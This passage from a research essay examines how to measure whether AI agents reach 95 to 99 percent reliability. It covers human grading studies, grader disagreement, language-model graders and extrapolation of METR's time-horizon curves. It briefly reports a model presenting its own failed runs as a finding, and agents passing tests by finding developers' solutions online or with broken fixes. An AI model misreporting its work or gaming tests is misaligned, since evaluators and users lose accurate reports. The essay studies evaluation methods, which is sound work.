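Four solutions is a very small sample. If half of all the agent's test-passing solutions were ready to use, a sample of four would still contain none about 6 percent of the time. METR's staff, rather than the projects' developers, also compared the solutions with the original ones. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent might have done better on code that fewer people depend on.

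A larger study by METR (2026) answered several of these objections. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models and 47 solutions by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know who or what had written each one.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human solutions. METR treated this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50 percent. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic grader, and their unadjusted scores were 35 points lower. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

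Some of the rejected solutions had passed the tests even though they didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. In other cases, the maintainers objected to the style or quality of the code. Those objections would matter to a company that has to maintain the code for ten years, but not to one that needs a script to run once. If evaluators record the reason for each rejection, as METR did, each company can work out a success rate for its own purposes.

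METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Maintainers' ratings improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

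The maintainers' rejection of human solutions is a bigger problem for measuring high success rates than METR's adjustment suggests. With only 47 human solutions, the true acceptance rate could easily lie between 54 and 80 percent. If maintainers accepted 67 percent of a new agent's solutions, its adjusted score would be 99 percent, but we calculate that the uncertainty in the human rate alone would put that score anywhere from 84 to 124 percent. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. It matters little for a gap of 24 points, but it is too large for the method to show whether an agent is 95 or 99 percent reliable.

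### How the large studies grade

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended hand grading to 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI system's result with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two graders of the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time.

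GDPval's method avoids defining "good enough", but it doesn't give a success rate. An agent exactly as good as the professionals would lose about half the comparisons that aren't ties, even if all the work on both sides was usable. An agent that won or tied 99 percent of the time would have to be much better than the professionals. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 from longer projects in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

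The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a success rate. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The freelancers took 29 hours on average and charged about $630. Three graders compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Individual graders agreed about 94 percent of the time. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In nearly half the failures, the work was complete but below a professional standard, which would be hard for a program to detect in a video or an architect's drawing.

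Graders can also break a job into parts. For *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's authors helped write its rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks one at a time. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, an average of more than 400 per paper. An expert needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so OpenAI used a language model to grade most attempts.

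Epoch AI wrote rubrics for its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in the October round met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. They don't say how many hours each item took, but they say that evaluating these tasks is more work than running most standard tests.

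In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person can notice this mistake, but a program checking that the report had data, a chart and a finding would probably have passed it.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard on any task. When graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard automatic tests.

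These averages are not success rates. Hong and colleagues point out that a person who submitted work scoring 65 percent would have it rejected or sent back for changes. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter.

An agent can meet nearly every requirement and still fail many jobs. Suppose each job has 20 requirements, missing any one of them fails the job, and the agent meets 99 percent of requirements overall. If it misses every requirement on 1 percent of jobs and none on the rest, it succeeds on 99 percent of jobs. If it never misses more than one requirement per job, it succeeds on only 80 percent. To measure reliability, the evaluator therefore has to count successful jobs, and to decide beforehand which missed requirements make a job a failure. IBTimes UK reports that on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a submission with a serious factual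 error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

Graders also have to agree on what counts as a pass. Kinniment and colleagues included work that requires judgment in METR's November 2026 report. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. The same designs would then have a success rate of zero by one standard and well above zero by the other.

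In another of the report's tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September, when it had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks. People judge the arguments in such a collection once, and a program can then compare any number of models' ratings with theirs. This makes new models easy to test, but it works only when the agent's job is to make a judgment. When the agent builds or writes something, someone has to grade each new result.

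### Too few experts, too many hours

Most work of this kind needs new grades, so an evaluator has to pay graders again for every agent and every run. Human baselines are different because an evaluator can time people on a task once and use the result for years. If an expert takes 20 hours to review one attempt, reviewing a single run of each of 300 tasks takes 6,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $600,000 per agent, or $1.2 million with two graders for every result. If each review takes one hour, two graders cost $60,000 per agent.

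Graders can be hard to find even with money to pay them, because only a few people may be qualified. METR found its four maintainers by emailing strangers and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews their peers judged to be high quality. They covered 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The nine remaining projects would each need their own maintainers, who are already busy reviewing code.

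Giving graders less time per item speeds up an evaluation, but the graders may then miss the kinds of fault that made hand grading necessary. A grader who spends ten minutes on a clinic's booking system probably won't try changing the opening hours. Graders should at least record how long they spent and what they tried, so that evaluators don't give a pass after ten minutes the same weight as one after a day.

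### Standards that move

A grader's standard can change within a day. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight of the 234 entries in a three-day AI safety competition. The organisers estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written comments. Schipper read seven in one long evening and the last the next day. A script that checked the scores showed that Schipper's standard had slipped by three quarters of a level over the eight reports.

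That is one judge's account of eight reports, but the same thing could easily happen to a grader with 300. If graders review all of one agent's work before starting on another's, a drift in their standard will look like a difference between the agents. Mixing the agents' work in random order prevents this. The overall success rate can still drift, so the evaluator should also slip some earlier items back into the pile and see whether they get the same grades.

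Standards also change over time. METR warns that open-source projects may expect different things from code as agents write and review more of it. This may already partly explain why METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the old human solutions. They rated those solutions 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the disagreement was probably about small details. If the maintainers were right to reject the solutions by today's standards, the rejections weren't noise, and dividing by 68 percent made the models look better than they are.

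### Graders who recognise AI work

Graders may be harsher or more lenient when they know or suspect that an AI system did the work. Even a slight bias matters when the success rate is near 99 percent. If graders recognise an agent's style and therefore reject one in 50 acceptable results that they would otherwise have passed, an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent will score about 97 percent.

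METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each solution, and it removed debugging files that would have identified the agents' work. It acknowledges that the maintainers may still have recognised some of the human solutions, which were already part of their projects. Hiding the source will be harder for long work, because a month's work contains thousands of lines of code, and perhaps a long report, in which to notice an agent's habits. Those habits may be impossible to spot in 17 changed lines, the average length of the human solutions in the study.

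Evaluators who hide from graders whether a person or an AI system did the work can check whether this succeeded by asking graders to guess after grading each piece. If the guesses are mostly right, evaluators can take work of known quality and compare the grades it got when graders thought a person had done it with the grades it got when they thought an AI system had.

### When graders disagree on one case in 20

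Two graders who agree on 95 percent of cases, slightly more often than the graders in the Remote Labor Index, can still leave an agent's success rate uncertain by 5 percentage points. Suppose they grade the same 1,000 runs. Both pass 945, both fail 5, and they disagree about the other 50. The agent's success rate is 94.5 percent if all the disputed runs are failures and 99.5 percent if all are successes. Further statistical analysis of the same grades can't determine which disputed runs succeeded.

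If two graders make mistakes equally often and independently, a 5 percent disagreement rate means each is wrong about 2.6 percent of the time. Either grader would then give a flawless agent a score of about 97.4 percent, well below 99 percent.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly all the grades are the same. If two graders each failed a random 10 of 1,000 runs without looking at them, they would agree on about 98 percent of the runs but probably have no failures in common. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often graders agree on which runs failed.

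A third person can settle the disputed cases, a step called adjudication. Under the same assumptions, the first two graders are both wrong on only about 0.07 percent of cases, so nearly all the mistakes are among the 5 percent they disagree on. The accuracy of the final grades therefore depends on how often the adjudicator gets those cases right.

| Disputed cases the adjudicator gets right | Wrong grades that remain |
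|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 97.4% | 0.2% |

If the adjudicator only guesses, the final grades are no more accurate than one grader's. An adjudicator who settles 90 percent of disputes correctly reduces grading errors to 0.6 percent, which is still more than half of the failures that a 99 percent standard allows. One as accurate as the first two graders would do better, but expecting that is optimistic because the disputed cases are likely to be the difficult ones. The adjudicator should therefore have more time than the first two graders and be able to run the work, read both graders' reasons and question them.

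Using two graders, with an adjudicator for disagreements, doesn't catch mistakes that both graders make. If a clinic's booking system breaks when the opening hours change, and neither grader tests that, they will agree that the system works and nobody will send the case to the adjudicator. Graders with different backgrounds, such as a programmer and a receptionist, are less likely to overlook the same thing.

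With a rubric, both graders know what to look for, and some matters of taste become matters of fact. Two people may disagree about whether documentation is good but agree that it doesn't explain how to install the program. However, more requirements also give graders more chances to make a mistake. If a job must meet 20 requirements and the grader wrongly rejects 1 percent of the ones it meets, only 82 percent of flawless jobs will pass. Many such mistakes have little effect on an average over hundreds of requirements, as in PaperBench, but when a job must meet every requirement, one is enough to turn a success into a failure. People should therefore recheck every requirement that decides whether a job passes.

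The evaluator can measure the graders' remaining errors by including work of known quality, as METR did with the human solutions. By the rule for perfect scores, showing that graders reject less than 1 percent of good work takes 299 good pieces with no rejections. Measuring how many faults graders miss also requires flawed work. The evaluator could create it by planting realistic faults in good work, though these may be easier to find than those agents leave.

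### Language models as graders

Language models are the obvious way to cut these costs. On PaperBench, OpenAI's grading model cost about $66 to grade an attempt that would have taken an expert tens of hours to grade. Its grades on individual requirements had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human grades. F1 combines the share of the model's positive grades that were right with the share of truly positive cases it found, and a perfect grader scores 1. That was accurate enough to compare agents when the best one reproduced only 21 percent of the work.

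For GDPval, OpenAI built an automatic grader that agreed with human experts on 66 percent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71 percent. This shows that the grader was nearly as good as a second expert at choosing between two pieces of work. But the experts disagreed with each other too often to be a precise standard, so these results don't show that either they or the grader could measure a success rate of 99 percent.

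Newer models are much more capable, but their judgment still has weaknesses that affect grading. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If an agent and its grader are the same model or come from the same company, they may also share a misunderstanding, and the grader will then approve the mistakes it causes. METR found that models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, which also suggests weak judgment, though rating arguments is harder than checking most office work.

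Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a sample graded by people to correct a model's grades. The model grades every run, and people grade a random sample of the same runs. For each run in the sample, the evaluator subtracts the model's grade from the human grade, then adds the average difference to the model's average for all the runs. If the model passes 97 percent of all runs, and people pass two percentage points more of the sample than the model does, the estimate is 99 percent. Unlike the noise formula for known error rates, this method doesn't need separate estimates of how often the model fails good work and how often it passes bad work.

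The correction removes the model's average bias, but it may not save much human grading when the success rate is near 99 percent. Suppose a model wrongly fails 2 percent of good work and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad work, and people grade 500 runs of an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time. We calculate a standard error of 0.63 percentage points for the corrected estimate and 0.45 points for an estimate from the 500 human grades alone. Adding the model's grades makes the estimate less precise here because the model makes mistakes more often than the agent does.

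A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's grades less weight when they are less informative. With the best possible weight, the grading model in this example reduces the number of human grades needed by 30 percent. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the same grader reduces the number by 87 percent. A large reduction in a trial on today's difficult tasks might therefore mostly disappear once agents become reliable.

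Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the grading model is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. At 99 percent success, an agent is right more often than most graders, human or artificial. To do better than this limit, the grader needs an advantage over the agent, such as a reference solution, a rubric or much more time to run the work.

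These methods also treat the human grades as correct. If graders wrongly fail 2 percent of good work, the corrected estimate will include that error, and its confidence interval won't reflect it. The evaluator should therefore pay for two graders and an adjudicator for the human sample before paying for a larger sample.

### Reviewing suspicious runs

METR's check for cheating on automatically graded tasks also depends on people. Language models and keyword searches flag some runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the grades. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget to finish, because an agent that ran out may have failed only for that reason. An evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, but METR doesn't say how much of that time these reviews take.

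One suspicious run is often a reason to read others. In its 2025 comparison of grading methods, METR discovered that the agent had sometimes found the original developer's solution online. METR excluded those runs, then read every other run on the same tasks and found a few more cases that its first search had missed.

This kind of review removes many false passes with reasonable effort, but the evaluator still won't know how many are left. To find out, people also have to read runs that nobody suspects.

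### An audit of 1,000 runs

Suppose an automatic grader passes 970 of 1,000 independent runs, and the evaluator can afford human review of 230. The reviewers check all 30 recorded failures and find that 20 were correct work. Stopping there would raise the measured success rate from 97 to 99 percent. But they also check 200 randomly chosen passes and find that two were failures. The table shows our calculation.

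| Recorded result | Runs | Reviewed | Wrong grades found | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Pass | 970 | 200 | 2 | 9.7 |

Two wrong grades in a sample of 200 passes suggest about 9.7 wrong grades among all 970. Adding the ten confirmed failures gives an estimated 19.7 failures, or a success rate of 98.0 percent. This is about twice as many failures as the review of the failures alone suggested.

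The estimate is imprecise. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for two false passes in 200 is about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, or between one and 35 false passes among the 970. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 95.5 to 98.9 percent. This range is slightly too wide because the calculation treats the 200 passes as a sample from a much larger number. However, it accounts only for uncertainty about the passes that nobody read, and would be wider if it included the chance that another 1,000 runs would turn out differently or that the reviewers were wrong.

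Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the passes, even though reviewers found most of the wrong grades among the failures. Even if they had found no wrong grades in the 200 passes, the lower end of the range would rise only to 97.2 percent. An evaluator who wants to support a claim near 99 percent therefore has to devote most of the review effort to passes.

Programs that flag suspicious runs can make reviewing more efficient. Suppose a program flags 70 of the 970 passes, and reviewers read all 70 and find nine real failures. They then read 200 of the 900 unflagged passes and find none. The estimate is now 98.1 percent, with a range from 96.5 to 98.1. That range is about half as wide as before and took 70 more reviews. But its lower end still depends on how many unflagged passes reviewers have read. To be 95 percent confident that no more than two of the 900 are wrong, they would have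 to read about 570 of them without finding a failure.

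## Reading a 95 or 99 percent horizon off a fitted curve

METR's success curve gives a chance of success for every task length, including lengths at which METR has hardly any tasks. Solving it for the length at which success is 95 or 99 percent therefore gives a horizon without any further tests. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the 99 percent horizon is typically about 5 minutes. A second formula, which fits METR's data roughly as well, gives 14 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives 19 seconds and the second formula gives 10 minutes.

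### METR's formula

The curve describes how an agent's odds of success change with task length. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time has odds of 99 to 1. The logit of a success rate q is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

It is 0 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 80, 2.94 at 95 and 4.60 at 99. METR assumes that the logit falls by the same amount, b, every time the task length doubles. An agent's success rate p(t) on tasks of length t then satisfies

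logit(p(t)) = b × log₂(h₅₀ / t),

where h₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon. (METR uses natural logarithms of the length, so its own slope is b divided by ln 2.) Setting p(t) equal to q and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

h_q = h₅₀ × 2^(−logit(q) / b).

A larger b makes the curve steeper and the horizons closer together. If b is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 1/5 of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/200 of it.

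For each AI model, METR chooses the values of h₅₀ and b that make the model's observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

### Two horizons from one curve

Since the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50 and 80 percent horizons determine all the others. The 99 percent horizon is

h₉₉ = h₅₀ × (h₈₀ / h₅₀)^3.3,

where 3.3 is logit(0.99) divided by logit(0.8). The exponent magnifies any error in the ratio of the two published horizons. If that ratio is too small by a factor of 2, the 99 percent horizon is too short by a factor of 10.

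The 80 percent horizon depends on an agent's results at every task length, so it isn't an independent measurement either. As METR explained in its January 2026 note on the method's limits, two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Better results on hard tasks can therefore lower the 80 percent horizon.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. METR's formula fits these results exactly, and the 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. A new version has the same success rates on the 15-minute and one-hour tasks but succeeds on 50 percent of the four-hour tasks. By our calculation, its 50 percent horizon rises from 1 hour to 2.5 hours, but its 80 percent horizon falls from 15 minutes to 8 minutes and its 99 percent horizon falls from 36 seconds to half a second,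 even though it does at least as well at all three task lengths.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2025, its 50 percent horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. The fitted curve always falls as tasks get longer, so it couldn't match this rise and came out flat. The two 80 percent horizons were therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI's model was the safer choice for half-hour jobs.

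Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. The fitting method penalises a failure on a task with a predicted 99.9 percent chance of success about as heavily as ten failures on tasks with a 50 percent chance. A few unexpected failures on tasks of a minute or less can therefore lower the curve at short lengths and raise it at long ones, which tends to make the 80 percent horizon too short and the 50 percent horizon too long. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80 percent horizon, to over 2 hours. We calculate that the same change would raise the 99 percent horizon from 19 seconds to about 4 minutes.

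### Five minutes or fourteen

Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had too little data to measure a 95 percent horizon with confidence. A researcher can extend the fitted curve instead, but must then assume that its formula holds far from most of the data.

Under METR's formula, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long (3 hours 12 minutes) would have a 95 percent horizon of 31 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of just under 5 minutes. If the 80 percent horizon were instead a quarter or a sixth of the 50 percent horizon, the ends of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, the 99 percent horizon would be 10 minutes or 2.5 minutes, respectively.

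The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive element:

p(t) = 2^(−t / h₅₀).

The 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability q is therefore h_q = h₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5). The 80 percent horizon is always about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, the 95 percent horizon is 71 minutes and the 99 percent horizon is 14 minutes.

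One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the result. Ord judged by eye that the formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, and called for a formal comparison.

METR's formula has a natural interpretation too. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, with task length acting like a chess rating. In the simplest version, the agent wins on a task of length t with probability h₅₀ / (h₅₀ + t), which is METR's curve when the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The post argues that this model explains the data about as well as a constant failure rate does.

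In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in favour of a more general formula, the Weibull curve:

p(t) = 2^(−(t / h₅₀)^k).

When k is 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a new analysis of METR's data that found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. This makes the estimated 99 percent horizon shorter than Ord had first thought and about a twentieth of what METR's formula gives, even though the two curves fit the data almost equally well. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before seeing the data, but concluded that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

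The fit can't show which curve is right at high success rates, because most of the information comes from tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For the 16-hour agent on tasks of just under 5 minutes, METR's formula predicts 99.0 percent success. A Weibull curve with the same 50 and 80 percent horizons predicts 98.4 percent, and a constant failure rate predicts 99.7 percent. We calculate that an evaluator would need about 2,400 independent tasks of that length for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing METR's curve from the Weibull curve. That is more than ten times the number of tasks in METR's whole set at the start of 2026.

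*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports the same result on other data, a large collection of mathematical programming problems. Exponential and logistic curves ranked the AI models in nearly the same order and gave similar 50 percent horizons.

### Opus 4.6 under different curves

In February 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 63 minutes. From these figures, METR's formula gives a 99 percent horizon of 9 seconds, and Ord's first formula gives 13 minutes. In March, METR corrected its regularisation mistake, which changed the two published horizons to 12 hours and about 70 minutes. Each moved by less than a fifth, but the 99 percent horizon roughly doubled to 19 seconds on METR's formula and fell to 10 minutes on Ord's.

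Barry fitted 11 alternatives to METR's curve to see how much the choice of curve mattered. One used a single slope for all AI models. Another multiplied METR's curve by 0.995, so that an agent always has at least a half percent chance of failure. A third was a Weibull curve, and several others, such as a moving average, didn't assume a formula. Reasonable methods changed the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. The estimates for most other models changed less.

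The differences are much larger at 99 percent. We worked out the approximate 50 and 80 percent horizons in the table from Barry's results, then extended each curve to 95 and 99 percent, which Barry did not do.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12 hours | 70 min | 5 min | 19 sec |
| The same with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 hours | 77 min | 6 min | 11 sec |
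| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8 hours | 96 min | 15 min | 2 min |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 min | 3 min | 8 sec |
| Constant failure rate | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 53 min | 10 min |

The last row takes its 50 percent horizon from the first row. Its 80 percent horizon is more than three times METR's, so a constant failure rate seems to describe this model poorly. The 99 percent horizons from the other four curves still differ by a factor of about 15.

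Barry also left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The curve with one slope for all models did best, though several others, including METR's own and the Weibull curve, did about equally well. This result is a good reason to distrust the 19-second figure, because it suggests that much of the difference between models' slopes is noise. It is weaker support for the 2-minute figure, because a curve can do best on this test by predicting better in the middle of its range while being wrong about the last one percent.

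METR's usual confidence intervals would not reflect this disagreement, because METR uses the same formula every time it resamples the data and refits the curve.

The short end of the curve is also fitted to a different kind of task. METR's January 2026 set includes 66 very short tasks, most of which take people seconds and involve a single step. Even if the tasks were independent, passing all 66 would show only that an agent's success rate is above about 95.6 percent. A 99 percent horizon of 19 seconds would therefore be an extrapolation, even though METR has tasks of about that length, and it would be weak evidence of how reliably the agent handles a small piece of real work.

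### Noise in the task lengths

Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. If a task recorded as ten minutes really takes an hour, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task. Barry estimated that 80 percent of single human baselines are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of 4.

To estimate the horizons without these errors, he added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extended that trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon fell by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 80 percent horizon rose by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

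The correction also brings the curves closer together. When we extend Barry's corrected figures, the first four curves in the table give 99 percent horizons between about 40 seconds and 2 minutes. That agreement is some reason to think the figures of 8 to 19 seconds are too low. But Barry warns against relying on the corrected numbers. He couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent in the best models' 50 percent horizons, or an increase of up to 50 percent in their 80 percent horizons. The method can also overcorrect, depending on how the errors arose.

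Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices. When he left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, about 15 percent of the set, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell by 40 percent. Most of the drop came from a few long machine-learning tasks that the model had done unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

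### A typical task and an average over tasks

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. "99 percent success on half-hour tasks" could therefore mean that the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time on a half-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it succeeds on 99 percent of attempts at half-hour tasks chosen at random.

Averaging 99 percent success across tasks of a given length is harder than reaching 99 percent on a typical task of that length. Suppose there are three half-hour tasks, and the agent succeeds 99.9 percent of the time on the easy one, 99 percent on the typical one and 60 percent on the hard one. Its average success rate is 86 percent. The easy task can't make up for the hard one, because its success rate can be at most one percentage point higher than the typical task's.

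Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the size of this effect using item response theory, the method from educational testing that also underlies *BRIDGE*. Moss let each task be easier or harder than others of its length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the AI models as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

Even a perfectly consistent agent can have a short 99 percent horizon, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent always solves tasks up to the difficulty of a typical 16-hour task and never solves harder ones. If every task were of typical difficulty for its length, the agent's horizon would be 16 hours at every success rate. If difficulty instead varies as much as Moss estimated and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we calculate that its 80 percent horizon is about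 4.4 hours and its 99 percent horizon is about 26 minutes. The agent would fail only the 1 percent of 26-minute tasks that are harder than a typical 16-hour task.

Moss argued that METR's 80 percent horizons describe typical tasks and are therefore too long by roughly a factor of ten. METR had reported a horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss got 21 minutes for a typical task and less than one minute for the average over tasks.

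METR's Thomas Kwa disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the points near one hour already include the unusually hard one-hour tasks. He said METR's figure is therefore closer to an average over tasks, and METR never calculates what a typical task would be. He compared METR's 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes, for what he took to be Opus 4.5, with Moss's figures of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for the average. Moss agreed that it was wrong to say METR's method measures typical tasks.

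Barry agreed with Moss that the average over tasks is the right thing to report, and he had built a similar model. But his 80 percent horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far shorter. Barry's best guess was that the difference came from tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than timed. Moss treated them like the timed ones, so an error in a task's estimated length counted as a real difference in difficulty. Barry calculated his horizons using only timed tasks.

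The claim that METR's 80 percent horizons are ten times too long doesn't hold up after this exchange. Still, of two careful analyses of much the same data, one puts the 80 percent horizon well below METR's figure and the other puts it at about twice METR's figure. Moss acknowledged in the comments that a proper estimate from the public data would depend heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. An estimate at 99 percent would depend on those assumptions even more, because the hardest few tasks of each length decide the result.

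Differences in difficulty between tasks also make it hard to infer from the shape of the curve how agents fail. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, as Ord first proposed, but a higher rate on some tasks than on others. Its successes on long tasks will mostly be on those with low failure rates, so the failure rate seems to fall with length. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a mixture can produce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon or less. The same curve is also compatible with failure rates that rise during a task. A constant failure rate could therefore still be right for single tasks, even though Ord's formula is wrong for the whole set.

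Zhao used the extra information in repeated runs of the same task to compare the possibilities. For the five best models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with timed human baselines. The result also rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as an equal spread of difficulty at every task length.

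### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others, with the same shape for every model:

logit(p(t)) = a − c × f(log₂ t),

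where a is the model's ability and c is the slope that all models share. A second version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Moss did, and allowed for repeated runs that tend to end the same way. This was necessary because 83 percent of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the simpler curve predicted, only about 60 percent would have been.

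Both new curves beat the best of METR's curves, the one with a shared slope, on all 12 measures of accuracy when tested on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The improvement came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and all three curves nearly coincided for the strongest models. The measures for particular horizons covered only 50 and 80 percent success, so the result isn't evidence that the new curves are accurate at 99 percent.

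A current agent's 99 percent horizon may well still lie in the flat stretch they found, from about 2 to 30 minutes. The horizon could then grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the agent, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would take a much larger improvement. To judge how much an agent has improved when its 99 percent horizon grows tenfold, a reader would need to know where on the curve the horizon started.

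### Whether the 99 percent horizon follows the same trend

If METR is right that horizons at higher success rates follow a trend similar to those at 50 and 80 percent, an evaluator could use the 50 percent trend, which is easier to measure, to predict how fast the 99 percent horizon grows.

The main evidence for METR's view is that Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times at 50 percent success (207 days) and 80 percent (204 days). Ord pointed out that a constant failure rate throughout a task would explain the match. If that rate halves every seven months, horizons at all success rates double every seven months. Any other curve that keeps its shape as it moves towards longer tasks would also multiply all its horizons by the same factor. The curve seems to keep its shape, since a shared slope performs well on unseen tasks and Ord observed that k has changed little as models improved.

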